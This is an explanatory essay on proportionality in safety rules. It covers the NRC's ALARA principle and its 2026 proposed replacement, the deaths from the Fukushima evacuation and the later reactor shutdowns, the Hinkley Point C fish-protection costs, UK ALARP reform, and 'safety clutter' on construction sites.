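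When the NRC last rewrote its radiation standards, in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It adopted the straight-line model as a matter of policy, because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold.

### What "reasonably" is worth in dollars

The word "reasonably" is meant to limit how far doses must be reduced. Under the linear model, one rem to one person and one millirem to each of a thousand people cause the same expected number of deaths, so planners add up doses in person-rem. The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, which it calculates by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the cancer risk per rem. With the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million per life and a risk of five in 10,000, the figure would be $7,100.

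Suppose ten welders have to repair a valve and would each receive 0.2 rem, or 2 person-rem in total. The plant could put up one or two lead screens.

| Measure | Cost | Dose avoided | Value at $5,200 per person-rem | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | $4,000 | 1.5 person-rem | $7,800 | +$3,800 |
| Second screen | $4,000 | 0.3 person-rem | $1,560 | −$2,440 |

The plant should install the first screen but not the second. Under the linear model, the second would prevent only about one death per 6,700 such jobs, at a cost of nearly $27 million. A plant that looked only at the totals, as the county did with its crash barriers, would buy both.

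### Why critics say it does not stop

The NRC now says that plants often go further than this. American plants differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a person-rem, but the amount is generally well above $5,200. They have an incentive to spend more, because an inspector may fault a plant for a dose it could have avoided, but nobody penalizes it for an unnecessary screen. According to the NRC, plants have come to treat every available means of reducing a dose as obligatory, however small the reduction.

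The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has made the same complaint, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026). Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that he supports ALARA at its core but agrees that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it (*A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, 2026).

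Avoiding a small dose can also injure people. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a worker who wears full protective clothing and a respirator to enter an area with airborne radioactive material. The equipment slows the worker down and may cause heat stress, which could do more damage than the radiation.

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says ALARA allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. He thinks it has become a political target because some people believe it requires the lowest possible dose at any cost. When the NRC rejected petitions in 2021 to drop both ALARA and the linear model, it similarly said that compliance depends on whether a plant has taken reasonable measures. It still considers that the correct reading.

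The argument is mostly about practice, and the NRC offers few numbers on that. Its own estimate suggests that the proposed rule would remove only a modest amount of waste, saving industry $9.53 million a year and regulators just under $1 million. Even if the country's 94 or so power reactors received all the industry's savings, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The NRC could not quantify every benefit, and its chairman expects new reactor designs to gain more than existing plants. But at $5,200 per person-rem, the total annual saving is equivalent to about 2,000 person-rem, or one fatal cancer. If the country's total annual dose rose by more than that, the quantified costs would exceed the quantified savings. Bahadori also pointed out that workers might demand higher pay if their doses went up, which could by itself cancel the savings.

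### The rule proposed in July 2026

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA. It cited "irrational results", such as requiring plants to protect people against doses lower than those they receive from nature. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because if the linear model is right, natural radiation causes cancer too. The useful question about any added dose is then how much it would cost to avoid.

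The NRC kept the model because it found no alternative that scientists agreed on and regulators could use. It also rejected relying only on fixed limits, with no further precautions below them, because that would require a safe threshold for cancer. It cited a 2020 review that concluded any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

A "graded approach" that sets specific duties at specific doses would replace every reference to ALARA. Employers would still have to train workers who might receive more than 100 millirem a year and individually monitor those who might receive more than 500. New guidance would also let a plant reject a protective measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided, as long as doses stay within the legal limits.

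The guidance addresses the critics' complaint because it gives plants a stopping point they can defend to an inspector. The reason for also eliminating ALARA is less clear. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told McDermott that she had expected the NRC to clarify "reasonable" without scrapping the principle, though she is open to persuasion. The NRC argues that a clarification would not have lasted. But it could have written the dollar value into the definition of ALARA, and it does not explain why that would have failed.

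Without ALARA, more would depend on the limits. The NRC (2026) described them as "well below levels associated with known health effects" when it announced the proposal. That is hard to reconcile with a slope that gives a worker at the limit a 1-in-400 chance of fatal cancer from each year's work. In practice few workers come near the limit, in good part because of ALARA practices, according to the proposal. Higley is therefore uneasy about keeping the 5-rem limit while dropping the principle. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2 rem a year. The industry replies that doses will stay low anyway, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

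Some other changes would loosen the limits. An employer could plan for a worker to receive up to 10 rem in one year if the worker's total over five years stayed within 25 rem. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, told Nuclear News that she didn't see how the NRC could allow this without considering a worker's lifetime dose. Companies could also apply for a higher public limit in particular cases without the present ceiling of 500 millirem.

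Lyman's main example of a change that could raise doses concerns effluents, the radioactive gases and liquids a plant releases in normal operation. The NRC would raise its standard for them from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated for a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site. That person's added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years would rise from 3.5 to 8.7 in 10,000. A plant that exceeded 25 millirem would have to consider remedies, but if none passed the cost test, it could propose a higher figure for itself, up to the public dose limit of 100 millirem.

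The NRC replies that real neighbours live farther away and receive much less. It also cites older studies by the Environmental Protection Agency of air emissions from 412 facilities, most of which gave nobody more than 1 millirem a year and none of which exceeded 10. This is reassuring about existing plants, but it also suggests that meeting the stricter figure costs them little. The change would probably matter most for new plants, whose designers could spend less on controlling releases. Bahadori argues that the very low limits make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants make their neighbours ill, and that even small increases would weaken that defence.

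The executive order's deadline for the final rule was 23 November 2026, and NRC officials said in March that they were on course to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). In a letter of 21 August, the NRC's chairman, Nieh (2026), refused Senator Patty Murray's request for more time for public comment, and the comment period closed ten days later. The NRC had not issued the rule by early December. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the expected date.

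### What low doses do

Cancer is so common that the effect of a low dose is very hard to see. If 10,000 people each receive 1 rem, the linear model predicts five cancer deaths beyond the about 2,000 that would happen anyway. Chance alone could easily move the total by 40 in either direction, so nobody could detect the extra five.

Those who think the model exaggerates the risk point out that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to small doses. They also note that the bomb survivors received their doses in an instant, while a nuclear worker's dose builds up over decades. Among the survivors, cancer deaths are proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, statistical noise increasingly obscures any effect. Regulators already make some allowance for these objections by assuming that risk rises less steeply with dose at low doses. A few researchers argue that low doses are good for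 people, but in 2021 the NRC found no compelling evidence for that.

The best evidence on the other side comes from studies of nuclear workers, because they measure small doses received over many years. The largest, INWORKS, follows about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. In the BMJ in 2023, David Richardson and colleagues reported that about 28,000 of them had died of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood). The death rate from these cancers rose by roughly 0.5 per cent for each rem of lifetime dose, so a worker with a career total of 10 rem had a rate about 5 per cent higher. If one worker in five would otherwise die of cancer, that is about one extra death per hundred workers with that dose, twice as many as the NRC's slope predicts.

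Most of the study's records don't show which workers smoked, although leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly. The slope was also about twice as steep below 10 rem, which could mean that low doses are more dangerous than the linear model assumes or that some bias is distorting the figures. The Million Person Study of American workers and veterans has also found a linear relation for some cancers, according to Nuclear News. Bahadori criticized the NRC for not acknowledging key studies that support the linear model.

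Together, these results make a safe threshold as high as 10 rem over a career unlikely. They can't show whether an extra 15 millirem a year from a plant's effluents harms anyone, and probably no study ever will. A regulator has to assume something about doses that small, and a dollar value per person-rem at least limits how much money a wrong assumption can waste.

### The evacuation of Fukushima

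In an emergency, people can die from the effort to avoid radiation. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The government ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to leave that night and extended the zone to 20 kilometres the next day. Around 160,000 people eventually left their homes, some by choice. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute directly to the radiation.

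Fukushima Prefecture has recognized more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", a category that excludes people killed directly by the earthquake or tsunami. Local panels decide case by case whether exhaustion, interrupted medical care or life in shelters contributed to the death. About nine in ten of the dead were over 65. The evacuation was probably responsible for most of these deaths. Some of the dead had lost their homes to the tsunami, but in neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed several times as many people as in Fukushima, the panels recognized fewer than a thousand disaster-related deaths.

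The first deaths came within days. Koichi Tanigawa and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that more than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes, many from cold, dehydration or worsening illnesses. In 2013, Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that the death rate among residents of five evacuated nursing homes was 2.7 times what it had been before the disaster. The rate varied greatly between the homes, and one had no clear increase. The distance travelled made no meaningful difference, which suggests that the care residents received mattered more.

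The UN committee estimated that leaving early spared adults inside the zone at most about 5 rem. Even if all 160,000 evacuees had avoided that much, the evacuation would have prevented roughly 400 fatal cancers, spread over decades, according to the linear model with the NRC's slope. Residents who stayed for years would have received higher doses, and young people who die of cancer lose more years of life than patients in their eighties. Still, with hindsight, the evacuation very likely killed more people than it saved.

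The officials who ordered it had no such figures. Explosions wrecked reactor buildings on 12, 14 and 15 March, and nobody knew how much radioactive material would escape or which way the wind would carry it. As late as 25 March, Shunsuke Kondo, the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people as far as 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have to leave. Given what officials knew, moving healthy people out of the 20-kilometre zone was a sensible precaution.

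The treatment of frail patients is harder to excuse. Doctors could foresee, without knowing anything about radiation, that bedridden people might die on a long bus journey without nurses. Planners could have prepared hospitals to shelter patients indoors for several days and then move them with staff and equipment. They would have needed to do this before the accident, because staff left and deliveries stopped even where the government had told people to stay inside. By the summer of 2011, officials also had maps of measured doses, so they could compare the risk of returning with the strain of another year away, at least for older residents.

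### The reactors that stayed shut

Japan also stopped its other reactors, and all of them were idle by May 2012. Two later ran for about a year, but no others restarted until August 2015. Utilities burned imported gas, coal and oil instead, and electricity became more expensive.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated how many people died because of the resulting rise in electricity prices. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, by as much as 38 per cent in some places. The economists measured how much less electricity people used as prices rose, then examined whether deaths in very cold weather increased more where prices had risen more and people presumably heated their homes less. They calculated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and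 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which held 28 per cent of the population.

They concluded that closing the reactors had killed more people than the accident. For the accident they used a count of 1,232 evacuation deaths, which is slightly below their estimate for the 21 cities and far below the prefecture's current total. The conclusion therefore now depends on deaths outside those cities. Scaling their estimate up by population would give about 4,600 deaths nationwide, but that is only a guess because prices, winters and heating differ so much across Japan. Many homes use kerosene heaters, for instance, so electricity prices would have affected them less.

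It is also difficult to separate the effect of prices from that of other changes, because the government was urging people to save electricity at the same time. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning, and that appeals rather than prices explained most of the fall in consumption. This weakens the claim that prices caused the deaths, but supports the broader claim that the electricity shortage killed people. Neither estimate includes deaths from the extra air pollution.

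Officials could have foreseen much of this. They knew that imported fuel would raise prices, and doctors had long known that old people die in cold homes and in heatwaves. Officials could not know whether another reactor was vulnerable to a tsunami, and the accident had just shown that the existing safety standards were inadequate. That justified stopping the reactors for inspection. It was a much weaker justification for keeping nearly all of them shut for several years, whatever their individual risk, when officials could have estimated the harm from each further winter.

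## Hinkley Point C: the dispute over £700 million of fish protection

Nuclear regulation protects wildlife as well as people. The French company EDF is building two large reactors at Hinkley Point C, on the Somerset coast, and puts the cost of protecting fish there at £700 million. People who want Britain to build faster cite this figure as proof that its regulators have lost all sense of proportion. Fisheries officers and conservation groups reply that the figure is misleading and that the plant threatens far more fish than its supporters admit.

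### Intake heads, a return tunnel and a "fish disco"

The plant will cool its steam with 132,000 litres of seawater a second from the Severn estuary, a nursery for many of the young fish that the fishing industry later catches. EDF estimates that without fish protection the plant would suck in more than 7 million fish a year, according to *Hinkley Point C*, a blog post by Slater (2026) for Natural England, the government's wildlife adviser.

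EDF is using three kinds of equipment to reduce the harm. Intake heads slow the incoming water so that fish can swim away from as close as 2 metres. Screens inside the plant catch the fish that get in anyway and pass them to a return system. World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point C completes 620-metre tunnel for fish* (2026) reports that the 620-metre tunnel for this system has been bored. An acoustic deterrent, nicknamed the "fish disco", will use sound to keep fish with good hearing away from the intake heads. The economist John Fingleton's report to the prime minister, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), puts the cost at £500 million for the intake heads, £150 million for the return system and £50 million for the deterrent.

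The Habitats Regulations create the legal pressure for these measures. Before an authority approves a project that might harm a protected site such as the Severn estuary, it must rule out damage to the site's integrity beyond reasonable scientific doubt, without considering the cost of protection. A project that fails this test can still go ahead if it has no alternative and serves an overriding public interest, but the developer must compensate for the damage, for example by creating new habitat.

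EDF itself proposed the deterrent, and the planning consent and marine licence of 2013 both require it. The company decided in November 2017 not to install it, according to *Update on Hinkley Point C Nuclear Power Station, Somerset* (2026) by the local fisheries authority, Devon and Severn IFCA. The design at that time used more than 250 underwater loudspeakers, which divers would have had to maintain in fierce tides and very poor visibility, according to EDF's *Fish protection measures at Hinkley Point C*. This extra protection for fish would have endangered divers for as long as the plant ran.

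EDF asked for the deterrent requirement to be removed from its discharge permit. In September 2022 the environment secretary refused because he could not rule out harm to the estuary (Devon and Severn IFCA, 2022). EDF applied again, and the Environment Agency proposed to agree because it does not regulate the taking of water from the open sea. The consent and the marine licence still required the deterrent, so EDF considered creating 900 acres of saltmarsh as compensation, which local farmers opposed. In late 2024 EDF began investigating a compact ultrasound device that crews can service from the surface.

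The fisheries authority blames EDF for seven years of delay. EDF answers that in 2013 nobody had thought of using this technology at a power station. That may be so, but the authority also says that after 2017 EDF made no attempt to develop a suitable deterrent and instead tried to have the requirement removed.

### A twelfth of a salmon or 4.6 million fish

Fingleton led a taskforce that the government set up in 2025 to find out why British nuclear projects cost so much. He reported EDF's estimate that the fish protection would save 0.083 salmon a year, or one every twelve years. It would also save 0.028 sea trout, 6 river lamprey, 18 allis shad and 528 twaite shad a year, although newer estimates put the number of twaite shad below 100.

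In *D&S IFCA challenges flawed evidence base and recommendations*, the fisheries authority replied that the plant would kill over 4.6 million adult fish a year, including 450 tonnes of cod, whiting and herring. The Wildlife Trusts, a federation of conservation charities, use the same count in *Why the Nuclear Regulatory Review is flawed* (2026) and attribute it to an analysis for the Environment Agency. They criticize EDF for relying partly on old data from Hinkley Point B, the previous power station on the site.

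These numbers do not contradict each other. Fingleton gave the number of fish that the equipment would save, counting only five migratory species. The fisheries authority gave the number that the plant would kill, including the far more numerous sea fish. Even if the 4.6 million figure is correct, it does not show how many of those fish any particular measure would save.

In its 2026 paper, the fisheries authority describes the expected loss as the "equivalent" of 4.6 million adult fish, because most of the fish killed in the pipes will be larvae and young fish. Biologists convert these into the number of adults they would have become. To use invented numbers, suppose the plant kills 100 young herring of 2 grams each, and ten of them would have grown into adults of 200 grams. The plant has then killed 200 grams of fish, but the sea will have 2 kilograms fewer adult herring.

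This explains much of the gap between the two sides' tonnages. EDF says that with the intake heads and return system, but no deterrent, the plant would kill 44 tonnes of fish a year, less than one small fishing boat catches. Slater puts the number at about 2.6 million fish for the same equipment. If both numbers describe the same fish, the fish weigh 17 grams each on average, so most are young. The conversion to adults is also open to argument. The Environment Agency's *Hinkley Point C Permit Variation EPR/HP3228XT/V004* compares several methods, including one based on how many eggs a fish would lay in its lifetime.

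Some of the conservationists' own figures are wrong. The Wildlife Trusts equate 4.6 million fish a year with 182 million over sixty years, but that rate would give 276 million. In a correction to his article *PM's ridicule of fish protection at Hinkley is no laughing matter*, Lloyd (2025) gave 182 million as the number the plant would capture every year. That makes more sense, since it takes many larvae to produce one adult.

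### What each fish costs

The £700 million figure is no clearer than the fish counts. Any coastal power station needs intake heads of some kind, so only the extra cost of the special design should count as fish protection, and EDF's total does not list that cost separately. In *EDF makes distorted claims about Hinkley C fish deterrent*, the Wildlife Trusts accuse the company of counting plant safety equipment as fish protection.

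They also wrongly accuse Fingleton of pricing the deterrent at £700 million. His report lists it at £50 million, though newspapers may have used the higher figure. The Institute of Fisheries Management's *IFM challenges ‘fish disco’ narrative* understates the cost of the protections, putting them at 0.12 per cent of the project's cost, even with the adapted intakes included. On the Wildlife Trusts' estimate of £46 billion for the whole plant, that would be £55 million, little more than the deterrent alone. The full £700 million is about 1.5 per cent.

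The table spreads each cost evenly over sixty years of operation and excludes interest and maintenance. Adding interest at 3.5 per cent a year would multiply every result by about 2.4.

| Equipment | Fish counted | Saved per year | Cost per fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three systems, £700 million | Salmon only | 0.083 | £141 million |
| All three systems, £700 million | Five migratory species | 552 | £21,000 |
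| Deterrent, £50 million | Five migratory species, if the deterrent alone saves them | 552 | £1,500 |
| Intake heads and return system, £650 million | All fish, on the estimates Slater gives | 4.4 million | £2.50 |
| Deterrent, £50 million | Adult equivalents, if it saves a tenth of 4.6 million | 460,000 | £1.80 |

The figure in the first row makes headlines but is the least informative, because it assigns the whole system's cost to one species that mostly avoids the area. Researchers from Swansea University tracked tagged salmon for two years and detected only two within a kilometre of the intakes. The fourth row assumes that every fish drawn into an unprotected plant would die. The last row depends on a guess about how well the deterrent works. It also assumes that the count of 4.6 million is for a plant without a deterrent, although the fisheries authority does not specify whether it is.

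The intake heads are already on the seabed, so only the deterrent remains to be decided. Under the marginal test, the fish it saves that the other two systems would miss must be worth its £50 million cost. At an assumed £2 a kilogram, the 450 tonnes of cod, whiting and herring would be worth £900,000 a year as seafood, while the deterrent costs about £830,000 a year before interest. Even if boats would have caught every one of those fish, the deterrent would have to save nearly all of them to cover its cost. The case for it therefore rests mainly on rare species and on the birds and larger fish that feed in the estuary, none of which has an agreed price.

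The evidence that the acoustic deterrent works is promising but narrow. In 2025 the Swansea team put ultrasound units around two of the four intake heads. EDF's *Trials show that Hinkley Point C’s Acoustic Fish Deterrent is Highly Effective* (2026) reports that one tagged twaite shad came within 30 metres with the system on, against 14 with it off. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but shad hear high frequencies, whereas cod, whiting, bass and salmon respond to lower ones. By June 2026 the fisheries authority had seen no trial results for the low-frequency version.

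EDF plans to seek approval for the device in late 2026 and hopes this will make the saltmarsh unnecessary. In February, Slater called the early data encouraging but wanted more monitoring before deciding whether EDF must do anything else. A press report that the campaign site nuclear-news reposted as *Hinkley Nuclear plant could be delayed again by demands to protect fish* (2026) said, citing a letter from EDF to residents, that Natural England would not let the plant start generating until EDF had paid for saltmarsh.

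If that is accurate, the delay could be a much greater loss than the money spent on the equipment. By Fingleton's figures, each reactor would avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by replacing gas. Delaying both by a year would therefore add nearly 10 million tonnes of emissions, and a year's electricity from the plant would be lost. Such a delay would be hard to defend for the sake of a residual loss of fish, when the plant could run while EDF created the marsh. The fisheries authority's best counterargument is that nobody can adjust the plant to kill fewer fish once it is running.

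Fingleton also argues that the same money would do more for nature elsewhere. Conservationists removed a weir from the River Monnow for £100,000, which reopened 160 kilometres of habitat, and adult salmon have since swum up the river. The argument is very strong for salmon, because the price of the deterrent would pay for 500 such projects. But removing weirs does nothing for cod or herring, which do not swim up rivers to breed.

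### Reasonably practicable and grossly disproportionate

Most of Fingleton's complaints about nuclear safety concern a different legal duty, which requires British employers to reduce risks to people until those risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty resembles the American ALARA rule for radiation but covers every kind of danger at work.

The Court of Appeal set out how to apply the "reasonably practicable" test in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), after part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The judges held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may omit a precaution only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the burden far outweighing the risk.

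ALARP deliberately demands more than the marginal test. According to Fingleton, people in the nuclear industry take it to mean that a plant at the top of the tolerable range of risk must adopt a precaution unless it costs ten times its benefit. At the bottom of the range, the factor falls to one. Suppose a filter would prevent half an expected death, a benefit of £1 million at the Treasury's value of about £2 million per life. The operator of a plant at the top of the range would have to pay up to £10 million for it, and the operator of one at the bottom only £1 million. This is partly reasonable, because estimates of rare accidents are often wrong and the people at risk do not share in the savings.

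The duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) does not apply to the fish at Hinkley, because it protects people. Unlike the habitats test, it also takes cost into account. Parliament could therefore abolish the gross disproportion test without changing the fish protection required at Hinkley.

Fingleton thinks the industry concentrates on "as low as" and forgets "reasonably practicable". His main example is the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) target for the dose to a plant's neighbours in normal operation. The target is 2 millirem a year, a quarter of what a passenger receives on a transatlantic flight. The ONR chose it because, under the linear no-threshold model, that dose gives a person a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer. Inspectors are supposed to stop asking for improvements once doses are below that level, but they and the plants' operators treat it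 as a goal to reach. In 2006 the ONR's predecessor tightened its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had barely changed. Cohen described a similar ratchet in the United States.

At the Treasury's value of a life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth £2 a year. A plant whose 10,000 neighbours each received the full 2 millirem could therefore justify spending only £20,000 a year to eliminate their dose. Fingleton describes filters in one reactor design that reduced exposure by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit, which by the same arithmetic is worth about a penny per neighbour per year. In another case, inspectors questioned the position of a fuel pool because it did not fit a lifting limit from a different type of reactor. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. The ONR eventually accepted the original design after a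 long and expensive argument.

Fingleton also blames the operators. They seldom calculate costs and benefits, and often find it easier to add equipment than to argue with an inspector. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue over earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94 million. These examples are persuasive, but outsiders cannot check how typical they are because Fingleton does not cite his evidence, partly to protect the people who spoke to him.

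### The government's response

The UK government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle. In *Building our nuclear nation*, published in March 2026, it promised to carry them out by the end of 2027 if Parliament has time. On some points it was more cautious than Fingleton. He wanted a new law to replace gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality, taking into account whether a precaution would stop a desirable activity. Ministers committed only to defining gross disproportion in law, after a consultation. They asked an expert panel to clarify which radiation risks are broadly acceptable, but kept the linear model and the legal dose limits.

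The government also softened Fingleton's most radical idea about wildlife. He had proposed letting nuclear developers skip the habitats assessment by paying a fixed sum into a nature fund, perhaps £1 million an acre for the most protected land. The fisheries authority objects that general payments cannot make up for damage to sea life. An acreage fee would fit Hinkley badly, because the harm there depends on how much water the plant draws, not how much land it covers. The government chose instead to look for ways to use existing plans, under which developers pay Natural England to improve particular habitats. It also promised guidance that would exclude purely hypothetical risks from habitats assessments.

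Conservation groups and more than 60 MPs have urged the energy secretary to reject three of the recommendations, which they say would weaken protection for nature. The Wildlife Trusts add that frequent rule changes create uncertainty, which slows building. They are right that Hinkley is a poor example to base the reforms on, because Fingleton left most of the affected fish out of his account. But the habitats test is still flawed, because it lets an authority demand expensive protection against a very small harm.

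The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* describes the first changes. The ONR now takes the lead on large projects that involve several regulators, and plant operators have promised to simplify their safety documents. A new Nuclear Commission, which would settle disagreements between regulators, needs legislation and should be fully operational by summer 2028.

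Lawyers have focused on the regulators' independence. In *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), barristers at 39 Essex Chambers warn that ministers are treating caution as inefficiency in a field where mistakes could be catastrophic. They expect objectors to go to court if a regulator seems to have put speed before its legal duties. The government plans to give the ONR a formal objective to further economic growth, climate policy and national security. That would give the ONR a reason to consider electricity supply as well as accidents, but it would also expose it to the production pressure that Reason saw in managers.

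## Construction sites: safety work that does not make work safer

Nuclear operators, according to Fingleton, often add equipment because that is easier than arguing with an inspector. Construction companies similarly add paperwork, often when no inspector has asked for it. *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, by the safety consultant David Provan (2020), cites a 2014 Deloitte Access Economics report that found companies impose about two-thirds of their requirements on themselves.

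In 2018 the researchers Provan, Rae, Weber and Dekker named this problem "safety clutter", the build-up of procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. Rae and Provan later distinguished "safety work", which manages and demonstrates safety, from "the safety of work", which is whether people get hurt. A form about falls is safety work, but it contributes to the safety of work only if someone puts up a guard rail because of it.

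Construction employs 9 per cent of Australian workers but had 23 per cent of the country's work-related deaths in 2023, according to *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025). Critics of safety clutter complain that companies spend time and attention on measures that do little to prevent such deaths, not that building sites are too safe.

### How clutter builds up

Rae and colleagues identified three mechanisms. One is duplication, where two activities serve the same purpose. Provan describes a company that made drivers file a form listing their route and planned breaks. It later fitted its vehicles with trackers, which an operations centre monitored around the clock, but drivers still had to fill in the form.

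Clutter also grows by generalization, when a company extends a rule beyond the hazard it was meant for. Many companies require a written permit for dangerous jobs. Some decided that because permits worked for those jobs, every job should have one. Crews then had to fill out five or ten times as many permits, got very quick at it, and stopped treating the dangerous jobs differently.

The third mechanism is over-specification, which means giving more detail than a task needs. In the notes to *What is safety clutter?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, Provan recalls a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable weedkiller sold in supermarkets.

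All three persist because adding a safety activity is easier than removing one. Every accident, audit and meeting is a chance to add something, but hardly anyone has the job of removing things, and a manager who proposes it may seem not to care about safety. Safe work method statements set out the hazards of a high-risk job and how to control them. A consultant told Lim and colleagues that these documents start short, but people add to them after each incident, and within a few years they run to as many as 50 pages. An employers' representative said that because nobody read the longest ones, companies had introduced a short card on which workers assess the same hazards again. This resembles regulatory ratcheting in the nuclear industry, except that construction companies impose much of it on themselves.

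### Why companies pay for it

Sociologists have an explanation for why firms keep useless paperwork even though it costs money. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, and keep these procedures loosely connected to daily work so that the work can carry on. Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to law in 1992. American civil rights law prohibited discrimination without specifying what employers had to do about it, so many set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote policies as visible evidence of good faith. Symbolic compliance is activity that shows conformity with a rule without serving the rule's purpose.

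Neither study was about building sites, but conditions there are similar. Australian employers, like British ones, must do what is "reasonably practicable", and often learn whether they did enough only when a court rules after an accident. Meanwhile, they must satisfy clients and auditors, who can check a signature much more easily than whether a crew works carefully. One contractor told Lim and colleagues about nine audits in 20 days. Another had four or five external auditors a year, each with a different view of what its safety system should contain.

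Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. Construction firms, which have an interest in less paperwork, helped fund the study, but union representatives complained too, saying that employers use signed documents to shift blame onto workers after an accident. Other interviewees described "defensive documentation", which companies keep mainly as protection against prosecution.

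The paperwork's value as legal protection is doubtful. According to Lingard, in *What is safety clutter, really?*, people in the industry consider this protection largely illusory. If a company requires a form before every job, prosecutors can easily use a missing form against it, even if the crew did the physical check. This argument is plausible, but it comes from safety managers and researchers, not from a review of court cases. Fear of liability still keeps the paperwork in place. When Provan asks people why they would not remove a measure they know to be ineffective, about two-thirds mention legal risk. The other third worry that it might be protecting someone after all.

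### Eleven types of clutter

In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to sort clutter from useful safety work. They held three focus groups of about seven hours each with 29 construction safety specialists. One researcher then spent about 200 hours on 11 North American building sites, following crews and supervisors through whole shifts. The crews and supervisors explained what they were doing, why, how long it took and whether it helped. The researcher did not ask them to name clutter, because workers in a pilot study had found the idea too abstract.

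From this material Raheemy and colleagues derived 11 types of clutter in four families.

| Family | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Overcomplicated | An online hazard analysis takes 45 minutes, and many steps do not apply to the job |
| Excessive | Overdone | A permit needs four signatures, though only one signatory has relevant oversight |
| Excessive | Repetitive | A crew has three meetings and starts work three hours after the first one began |
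| Irrelevant | Misguided | A welder has to take training that has nothing to do with welding |
| Irrelevant | Misplaced | A crew holds its pre-job meeting in a trailer, long before the work begins |
| Irrelevant | Dead-end | Workers submit near-miss reports to meet a target, and nobody uses them |
| Inaccessible | Unreachable | Weak internet on site cuts workers off from the system for reporting hazards |
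| Inaccessible | Noisy | A form has dozens of minor boxes that distract from the serious risks |
| Inaccessible | Buried | Lessons from past incidents sit in PDF files where a search returns hundreds of results |
| Invalid | Incorrect | A company uses its overall injury rate to judge the risk of deaths |
| Invalid | Obsolete | New workers learn about tasks that the job no longer involves |

The overall injury rate counts every injury above a low threshold, so minor injuries dominate it. Because these mostly have different causes from deaths, a company can improve its rate without making a fatal accident less likely.

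The first three families in the table are "conditional" clutter, meaning a better design could make the activities useful. For example, a company can shorten the hazard analysis or hold the meeting beside the work. The invalid family is "pure" clutter, which a company should remove because it rests on a false assumption or on conditions that no longer exist.

These labels apply to parts of an activity, not the whole. A near-miss reporting system may be valuable even though half the reports lead to no action. The checklist that nobody reads is also hard to label as a whole. If workers skip it because it has fifty items, they might well use a list of five.

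Provan's worst example of clutter comes from a mine where workers filled in a risk-assessment card before each job. He and the managers went through a month's cards, about 8,000, and found only two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken and the job had to be done, so the worker did it and went back to ticking boxes. Provan concludes that the cards were useless, but the worker had used them to report a real hazard twice, and nobody acted on it. Raheemy and colleagues would call this a dead end. The mine could have fixed it by having a supervisor read the cards each day, though finding one broken machine a month may not justify reading 8,000 cards.

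Raheemy and colleagues chose sites for variety, so they cannot estimate how common each type is. They recorded which activities people in the industry consider wasteful, but did not measure whether those activities reduce injuries. They say more evidence is needed before anyone can claim that clutter causes serious injuries, but argue that it takes up time and attention that crews could give to the most dangerous work. Some of their interviewees, and many of Lim's, describe this happening. One contractor's employee spent about 70 per cent of some weeks on administration and 30 per cent on site.

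Workers' opinions are useful evidence about wasted time but weaker evidence about whether a check protects anyone. If a check prevents one fatal mistake in 10,000 uses, nearly everyone who performs it will find that it made no difference. Managers can be wrong too. Those at a mine in Papua New Guinea told Provan that their risk-assessment cards were useless because the cards were in English, which the workers did not speak. He found that English-speaking supervisors were laying out a dozen cards at the start of the shift, asking each worker about the job and writing down the answers. He called it the best pre-start conversation he had seen in 20 years.

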